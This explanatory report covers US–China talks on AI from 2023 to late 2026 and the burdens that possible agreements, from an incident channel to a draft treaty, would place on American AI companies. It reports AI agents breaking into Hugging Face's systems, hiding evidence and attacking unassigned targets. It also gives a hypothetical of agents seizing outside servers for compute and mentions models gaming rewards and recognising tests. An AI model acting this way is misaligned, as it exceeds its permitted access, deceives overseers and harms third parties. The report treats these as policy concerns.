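# US–China Cooperation on AI and Its Effect on American AI Companies

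## The talks between Washington and Beijing since 2023

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 their governments have met occasionally to discuss its dangers. The two countries are rivals for the lead in the technology, and Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China in order to stay ahead. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of a serious AI incident.

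The two governments had not agreed to slow AI development. Talks about risks have little effect on American companies, but a limit on development could hurt them a great deal, and how much would depend on whether Chinese companies accepted the same limit. In public debate, people tend to mistake news of talks for news of a joint slowdown, or to attack a joint slowdown with arguments against the United States slowing down alone.

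### Terms and companies

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In a May 2026 television interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the American side, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three leading companies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces the interview. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are the other large American developers. The best-known Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

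Training a model means adjusting a vast set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once the weights are published, nobody can withdraw them from circulation. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, whereas the leading American companies mostly keep theirs on their own servers and charge for access.

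Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that developers need to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia makes the most sought-after chips, and Huawei is its main Chinese challenger. After visiting Beijing in May, President Donald Trump said the United States was ahead because it let AI companies build their own power plants.

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its abilities. A developer can do this without access to the stronger model's weights, by sending it many questions and collecting the answers. In June 2026 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House adviser on science and technology, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable in this way to help create its K3 model, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026).

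Export controls are legal limits on selling or supplying technology, here mainly advanced AI chips and access to them. In November 2026, the best Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could get under license was the H200, a second-tier chip, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

The official record begins in November 2023, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of AI. It was Xi's last visit to the United States before 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Chinese officials call what the leaders agreed there the San Francisco consensus, and they cited it when the talks opened six months later.

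Those talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, which appears in Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), the chairs were Yang Tao, who ran the ministry's department for North America and Oceania; Seth Center of the State Department; and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The Chinese delegation also included officials from China's science, planning and industry ministries and its internet regulator. Each delegation explained how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing about them. The Chinese delegation also argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and protested American restrictions on China's AI sector.

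The meeting produced no joint statement, cooperation project or new framework of rules, as Geopolitechs later noted, partly because the two governments wanted different things from it. Beijing gave the lead to diplomats who manage relations with America and kept the agencies with technical responsibility for AI in a supporting role. It seems to have valued the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once valued climate talks. Washington sent security and technology officials who wanted a narrower channel for discussing safety and misuse, and they used it to complain about China's own misuse of AI. The Chinese responded by complaining about chip controls. The Americans also would not endorse a central role for the United Nations. Much of this account of motives is inferred from who attended, but it fits the public accounts.

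Both governments described the tone of the first meeting as constructive, and Geopolitechs regards a calm conversation between such rivals as progress in itself. But a first meeting is most useful when a second follows soon, and official talks devoted to AI did not resume until September 2026.

The one specific commitment of the Biden years came from the last meeting between Biden and Xi, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima in November 2024. Afterwards the White House announced that both sides had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over decisions regarding the use of nuclear weapons". The two countries' leaders had never before formally stated such a limit on AI. The limit covers only decisions about using nuclear weapons, and it gives neither government a way to check what the other does.

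After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration was lukewarm about reviving the AI talks, though many people had expected him to do so. For more than a year, its dealings with Beijing over AI were mostly about chips.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing on May 14 and 15, 2026, and discussed AI with Xi. The summaries China's Foreign Ministry published on those days, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), do not mention AI, although the first mentions tourism and a review of the guard of honor.

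Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on May 19, in answer to a reporter's question, that the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and had agreed to launch a dialogue between their governments. The White House had by then published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the trip, which opens with trade and an invitation for Xi to visit Washington in the fall, but it had not formally announced an AI dialogue.

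Americans heard about the AI discussions through interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had talked about guardrails, then added that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", but said he did want some. Bessent was more definite. On CNBC he promised a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", meaning groups such as terrorists and criminals. This is much narrower than what Guo described, because it concerns a danger from third parties and would not require either government to restrain its own companies' research.

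The gap between the two accounts is weak evidence that Washington was reluctant, because each government also published what suited it on other subjects. In The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), a consultancy's comparison of the official accounts, Taiwan is the most important issue for the Chinese but is missing from the White House fact sheet, while rare earths, the metals that American manufacturers need from China, appear only in the American account. On AI, the Chinese account soon became the common one. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from Tsinghua's CISS, a security research center in Beijing, repeats it almost in Guo's words. By July the American press was treating the May agreement as settled and looking ahead to a first meeting before Xi's trip, as in the Washington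 Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Over the summer, OpenAI and outside researchers disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into another company's systems and tried to hide the evidence. Both governments now had to consider that such an attack could cross a border before anyone knew whether a person had ordered it, and that the country attacked might blame the other.

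In early September, officials were preparing what Chen described as the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. The Americans wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and had suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information to prevent such attacks. They also planned to raise distillation. Chinese officials pressed for the meeting, which they saw as a major outcome of the coming summit. Chen's sources spoke of a meeting in mid-September, but a Treasury spokesperson said that the two sides "may meet in October".

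The September 20 meeting in New York was a round of trade talks, with Vice-Premier He Lifeng leading the Chinese delegation and Bessent the American one. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, mentions AI only in its headline and last sentence. Four days later, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called the exchange the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had already held their first AI dialogue in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

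The New York exchange appears to have made little progress. People involved on the Chinese side said that time had been very short and that both countries planned to take up specific questions in November, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account with links to Chinese state media.

Xi then went to Washington for three days of meetings that began on September 24. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi asked for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology. On September 26 both governments published results, and this time their accounts overlap. Both include the incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange to follow by November. Because they appear in both official texts, these are the best-supported outcomes of the 2026 talks.

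The American and Chinese accounts differ in naming and in the amount of detail. The White House called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and stated that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) also attributed the wording to both leaders. But the Chinese Foreign Ministry called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and Chinese official accounts have continued to use "AI". In American official texts, SI is the administration's preferred name for AI and does not imply systems beyond human ability. Trump explained the change by saying that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

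Trump's spoken remarks were less conciliatory than the written results. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and complaining that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind. He also ruled out opening American technology to China. The remarks show that he thought little had been conceded, but they don't contradict the agreement, since a government can run a warning line and a dialogue without slowing AI development.

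Bessent described some of the American expectations for the dialogue on November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should let the two countries exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and should help prevent misunderstandings between them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes the prepared text, which records only one government's hopes for the agenda. The Chinese summary listed neither item, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out, and neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would count as an incident.

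### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on November 19 at that year's APEC summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington had tightened its chip rules. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to a Xinhua report reproduced in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese readout also recorded a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI. China published its account first, and the Americans had not yet published theirs when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared.

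A day later, Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not act autonomously in major military actions. He counted this among the trip's main achievements.

The evidence for this understanding is thin. No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's sentence about human control, which appears in a Chinese text, states a general principle compatible with the understanding. But the Chinese Foreign Ministry named no limits on military systems, according to a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The military rule comes from an American interview, and there is no document in which both governments accept it.

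It is also unclear what the rule would be. Bessent's first wording covers any military decision, which would include a drone's choice of target. But later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A commander could satisfy that version by approving an operation once and leaving each strike within it to software. Centrum.cz asked which version the administration meant, and Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

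Another difficulty, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, is that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under the pressure of war may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The human's role might then be only to press the button. Shenzhen covers much more than Lima, extending from nuclear weapons to military operations in general, but it has a weaker basis.

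Bessent told CNBC that the understanding was separate from the commercial race, and that American companies had to stay ahead because their models were the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese ones that attackers were using. On this view, nothing agreed in Shenzhen affects what Anthropic or OpenAI may build.

On November 20 Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and he told Fox News that the two countries would work together on "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. But at the APEC summit he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The statements are consistent if he objects to worldwide rules but would accept a few that he and Xi agree on. He has not said what those rules would be, and American companies have nothing to comply with until one of the governments puts a guardrail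 in writing.

### The November dialogue and the Miami meeting

As of early December, there was no public report that the dialogue promised for November had taken place. A week before the end of November, the Taiwanese daily UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed November 27 as the date and were preparing the session within the trade consultation mechanism, partly in person and partly online. No other outlet is known to have given that date. A November 24 commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), said only that the next dialogue was due in November.

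That silence does not prove that anyone canceled the talks. Xinhua gave the September exchange a single sentence, and a short session among trade officials could get as little coverage. The next round may also have been delayed. Both official accounts had pointed to November, but UDN wrote that the governments had agreed in September to hold it in the fourth quarter, which would give them until the end of December.

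Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The advance reports focus on trade and give no agenda for AI. The leaders' most pressing deadline is January 10, 2027, when their tariff truce, which they extended by two months in September, runs out.

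## What an agreement could require, from warning channels to a joint slowdown

The incident channel would burden companies the least of the AI agreements that Washington and Beijing might reach, and both governments have already accepted it in writing. A joint slowdown would burden companies the most, since they would have to hold back the models they compete with. Exchanges of test methods and research fall in between, because companies would share some of what they know but could still build whatever they liked.

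### The incident channel

The White House's September fact sheet described the channel in one sentence, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes: the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Two days later, the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the announcement gave no starting date and did not say what each government would tell the other. China's statement gave no more detail. Neither government appears to have published these details since, or to have defined an incident, so any account of how the channel would work must rely on outside proposals.

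The most detailed of these comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which Elmgren and Koh published after the May summit, makes provisional recommendations. It defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Its examples include the theft of a frontier model's weights by criminals or terrorists, followed by uncontrolled copying around the world, and a hijacked AI system that attacks critical infrastructure in several countries. The definition excludes a gradual decline in a model's performance and attacks that are clearly the work of a state.

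The exclusion of state attacks would be hard to apply, because in the first hours of a cyberattack, when a warning is most useful, the victim often cannot tell a runaway program from a foreign intelligence service. The channel would be of little use unless the governments agreed to send warnings before they knew the source of the attack.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department handle notices on the American side, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. On the Chinese side, the Foreign Ministry would handle them with similar help from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's lead AI regulator. They propose civilian bodies because military contacts may be especially vulnerable to political disputes.

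The existing US–China hotlines have a poor record. A call on the Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice. Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. These lines also don't connect the two countries' AI specialists.

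Choosing the agencies may take time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in governing frontier AI, including the Treasury, which leads the talks. None is clearly responsible for testing models or for diplomacy with China. In China, responsibility is similarly split among ministries, regulators and security services.

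A notice would contain facts about the incident in a standard format, and the two governments would settle blame elsewhere. Sending one would be voluntary, and receiving one would create no duty to act. Elmgren and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", which to them suggests regulation. Slides from a May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe an incident report as a formal notice to a designated authority, and information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments.

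*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, an IAPS paper by Godek and Elmgren, recommends a standing AI dialogue that would continue between emergencies, with regular meetings and a narrow scope. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defense ministries signed in 1998. Under it, officers from both countries meet to discuss the safety of ships and aircraft that operate near each other. Participants in the AI dialogue would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, write the procedures for notices and review each incident afterwards. Company representatives would join some working groups alongside technical officials and cybersecurity specialists.

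The maritime agreement is a better model for the dialogue than for the emergency line because it is essentially a schedule of meetings. It did not prevent the Hainan collision three years after it was signed. Beijing canceled the meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI dialogue built the same way would probably also lapse when relations worsened, so the emergency line would have to keep working without it.

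Each government would impose the channel's requirements on its own companies. A government can warn only about what it knows, and Elmgren and Koh concede that neither country has a well-developed system for collecting domestic incident reports. Companies would have to report a serious incident within hours, before they fully understood it, and in enough technical detail for outsiders to recognize it. They would not have to share model weights or training methods.

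A company's lawyers might worry more that an early report could be treated as an admission of fault. State attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Companies have a reason to delay reporting unless the law protects those that report early.

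### A hypothetical incident

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model overnight, and the model's agents start breaking into outside servers to get more computing power. Some belong to a cloud company in Shanghai that runs hospital systems. The developer's staff notice after two hours and shut the agents down. By then the agents have left copies of their attack program on machines around the world, and the hospital systems are failing. Engineers in Shanghai can see only that the attack is coming from American addresses.

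Under the IAPS design, the developer would call CAISI, whose engineers would judge that the event qualified, since patients were in danger and only a large, fast response would help. The State Department would then send a notice to China's Foreign Ministry and Cyberspace Administration.

IAPS has not published a template for such a notice. A useful notice would state when the attack began, what kinds of systems it affects, which traces identify the program, what the developer has already shut down, and whom to call. The Chinese regulator would pass the traces to the cloud company, which could find the program and remove it. Specialists would answer each other's questions over the following days, and the two governments would review the case at the next meeting of the dialogue.

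Beijing could doubt a notice calling an attack accidental, since a government that had ordered the attack could send the same notice to hide its role. But Chinese engineers could check the technical details. If the traces proved accurate and the attack subsided once the engineers acted on them, an accident would look more likely. Regular exchanges outside a crisis, which Elmgren and Koh recommend, would also help because officials would already know the people sending the notice.

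The example assumes that the developer notices quickly and reports honestly. If its staff had taken a week to find out, the Chinese government might already have retaliated. The channel also would not stop the agents from escaping.

### Test methods and non-state actors

Governments could go further and compare how they test models before release, as Bessent proposed in November. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the talks should go no further than a modest exchange of technical practices, with nothing to negotiate. They would limit the exchange to shared technical risks such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models.

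Researchers at Tsinghua CISS start with three categories from the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks. The first two overlap with the American pair's topics, so finding an agenda should not be the main difficulty.

Exchanging safety-testing methods would require little of a company. Its staff might explain how they check whether a model can help someone break into a network or build a weapon. They would have good reason to keep the test questions private, because questions that leak into training data no longer give reliable results, and a detailed weapons test can itself be dangerous. The exchange is meant to help each country catch dangerous abilities before release, including in models its own companies did not build.

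The protocol that Bessent promised in May, on keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, would require more. Neither government has published a draft. For the protocol to have any effect, companies would have to guard their weights against theft, check who their customers are and watch for misuse. The leading American companies can do this on their own servers, but developers that publish their weights, such as Moonshot and Alibaba, cannot, so a serious protocol would require them to delay or withhold some models.

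American companies already face some requirements of this kind. The Center for American Progress reports that the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The administration exempted Chinese open-weight models from its unpublished testing framework. A protocol that bound both countries would therefore add fairly little to what American companies already do, but might require much more of their Chinese competitors.

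### Five deliverables, and the sharing of research

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress proposed five steps the two governments could take. They would set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. They would define what counts as a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI, as opposed to ordinary commercial competition, so they would know in advance what might justify slowing down. A working group would compare how each country uses testing and restrictions to pace development. The governments would declare alignment and control research a public good that developers ought to publish. Trump and Xi would also issue a joint statement on the risk of losing control of AI.

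The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a Chinese state television post, so the American think tank was offering to start from a distinction Beijing had already drawn. The September summit produced the incident channel, a version of the red phone, and a promise of another meeting, but no definition of a genuine security threat. No public document commits the dialogue to discussing the pace of AI development.

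The proposal to share alignment and control research would require the most from companies. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and control research aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it pursues other goals. The Center for American Progress argues that neither gives a company or a country a lasting advantage. If one developer finds a better method and keeps it secret, another is more likely to build a system that nobody can control. The Center adds that American companies might gain from publishing even if Chinese companies did not, because Chinese developers could build the methods into the open-weight models that people everywhere download.

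This argument is convincing for methods that only make a model safer, but many methods do more than that. Training models on human feedback began as alignment research and ended up making chatbots pleasant to use, so a company that had published every detail would have helped its rivals build better products. The Center for American Progress limits its recommendation to alignment and control and wants companies to keep guarding other technology. Somebody would still have to decide which category the results in each paper belonged to.

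Joint testing could take several forms, and the burden on a company would depend on which one the governments chose. In the mildest, each government would run the same agreed tests on its own country's models, and the two would exchange results. A company would reveal what its models can do, but not how it built them. In a stronger version, testers from the other country would query the models directly. MacCarthy and Schonander exclude model access, which would rule this version out.

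Chinese state media raised the idea of joint testing "and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm, and the Center for American Progress wanted the working group to find out what that meant. The center also suggested that the Americans open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions, which would have required OpenAI to let Chinese officials study one of its worst failures.

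The American research group IFP recommends that the two governments use the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to start work on ways of checking compliance. This would not require any company to slow down yet, but it would prepare the governments to ask for a slowdown.

### Amodei's three steps

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that a company can keep building its next model while it holds a finished one back for more safety tests, so the delay does not slow the growth of capabilities inside the company. A limit on development does slow that growth. People in the industry call this stronger measure pacing, which means deliberately slowing development, without necessarily stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking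 the US government to support pacing internationally, but they did not say how it would work.

In September, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, offered a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei argued that action was urgent because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

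The plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on its own and wants governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult for competitors.
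3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it.

The plan involves China only at the third step, a global agreement, which its summary covers in the least detail. Each step would affect American companies very differently. Letting evaluators in would expose a company's secrets but wouldn't have to slow its work. Limits among democracies would slow American companies but not Chinese ones, and only a global agreement would slow both.

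In a second essay on November 30, Amodei added measures that Anthropic would take alone. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* lists them. Anthropic delayed starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research aimed at making later models more capable. It also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. The post objects that outsiders can't confirm the training delay because they never saw the original date.

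Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads this as an objection to an American pause that China does not join, and complains that Amodei never says whether a universal pause would be desirable.

Companies would also have to disclose more about themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Information about how a company divides its compute would be useful to its competitors.

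### OpenAI's evolving limits

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before building anything beyond the current limit, which would move as safeguards improved. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI had stopped training and testing its strongest models in September to work on safety and security, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards.

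The idea came from an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier. As Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports, Pachocki wanted developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the model's average loss is

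L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Better models score lower, so a limit would be a floor that no developer's model could go below until monitoring had improved.

Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki did not give a figure for the first limit or a date. Altman linked the proposal to the White House Accord, a safety agreement that Trump and six American technology companies signed on September 29. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". No Chinese company signed it. OpenAI's limits could become part of a US–China agreement only if the two governments imposed the same minimum standard on Chinese developers.

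A developer would have to publish its model's loss and stop training when the loss reached the floor. Publishing alone would put the developer at some disadvantage. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI hesitated before releasing its own figures because they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit. Loss describes only the first stage of training, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. This can make a model far more capable without changing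 its pretraining loss.

The figures support Kaplan's argument. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, sets the loss of several OpenAI models beside their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

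A floor at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was the stronger model.

Kaplan also thinks developers would learn to game the number, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them toward more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, this training can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's own automated tests, models with larger pretraining showed less misaligned behavior, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is evidence against restricting pretraining first, but it is weak because models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, as Kaplan acknowledges.

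Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz still finds the measure useful, and quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR who considers it much better than counting compute, since developers keep getting more out of the same chips.

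These objections are strongest against a limit based on loss alone, which Pachocki did not propose. Kaplan would combine five measures: tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, a record of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors working inside the company, and a waiting period before developers use a new model to build the next one. Together, these would be harder to game. But a treaty needs terms that two suspicious governments can interpret the same way, and more measures would give them more to dispute.

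### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a much more ambitious scheme, Plan A, in *AI 2040* in July 2026. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the aim of "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely".

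Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the project, describes how the plan would start with the two governments taking joint control of the supply of new chips, which is possible because so few companies design or manufacture them. The governments would then trace existing chips through sales records and the huge power demands of data centers. The group estimates that they could find 98.5 percent. All these chips would go into licensed data centers that inspectors from the other country could visit.

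Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but only in those data centers and up to a shared ceiling on capability. Both governments would raise the ceiling together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and use AI systems at that level to work on alignment. Progress would not feel slow to customers, because the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo.

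An American company would find the plan's openness harder to accept than its ceiling. Outsiders could see how developers train their models, an idea that Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* discusses. New algorithms would then spread to every competitor, including Chinese ones. The planners accept this and try to make progress depend mainly on larger training runs, which inspectors can see. A company whose advantage lies in secret training methods would lose most of that advantage.

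The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains at length how the governments would make all chip use visible but includes no procedure for deciding matters such as when to raise the ceiling. If American officials judged a new model safe and Chinese officials did not, a company could have a finished data center and not know when it might be allowed to use it.

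### The draft treaty

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned for years that superintelligence could kill everyone. Its 2025 paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) contains a full draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop frontier AI development, possibly for decades.

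The treaty measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Developers could not train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

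These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 took roughly four times the maximum training compute, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B roughly five times; both date from 2025. People could continue to use such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system. A higher limit could easily miss frontier models. IT之家, citing Kaplan's article, reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

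The treaty would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence, because better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without seeking approval. A single discovery can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. The governments would therefore have to stop thousands of specialists from doing their present work, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check that the work had stopped.

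Scher and colleagues concede that the treaty would give up the American technological lead and useful AI systems that companies would otherwise have built, and that it would hurt industry and financial markets. They accept these losses because they think alignment is nowhere near solved and because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent. Readers who think the chance is a small fraction of that, or that developers can solve alignment as they go, will find the losses far too large. Someone who accepts the 10 percent figure may find Plan A too risky, since companies would continue to build more capable systems under it.

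No government supports the treaty, and its drafters admit that the political will does not exist. They suggest working up to it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building, which is roughly what the incident channel and the dialogue offer now. MacCarthy and Schonander want the same modest exchanges but don't want them to lead to an arms-control deal. An American company can therefore support the early steps without accepting the treaty, though some of the other supporters will probably want more.

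### Demands on companies

| Agreement | What a company would have to do or give up | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Report serious incidents to its own government within hours, with technical details | Both governments agreed to it in September; no operating rules published |
| Exchange of test methods | Explain how it tests models before release | Bessent wants it in the dialogue; no agreed text |
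| Keeping models from non-state actors | Guard weights, check customers and watch for misuse; open-weight developers might have to withhold models | Bessent promised a protocol in May; no draft published |
| Publishing alignment and control research | Let competitors use its safety methods | Center for American Progress proposal |
| Joint testing | Reveal what its models can do, and possibly let foreign testers question them | Chinese state media raised it; no agreed plan |
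| Amodei's three steps | Admit outside evaluators, then accept common limits on the pace of progress | Anthropic has committed to the first step |
| Evolving limits | Publish its loss and other measures, and stop at each limit until monitoring improves | OpenAI proposal to other developers; no figure for the first limit |
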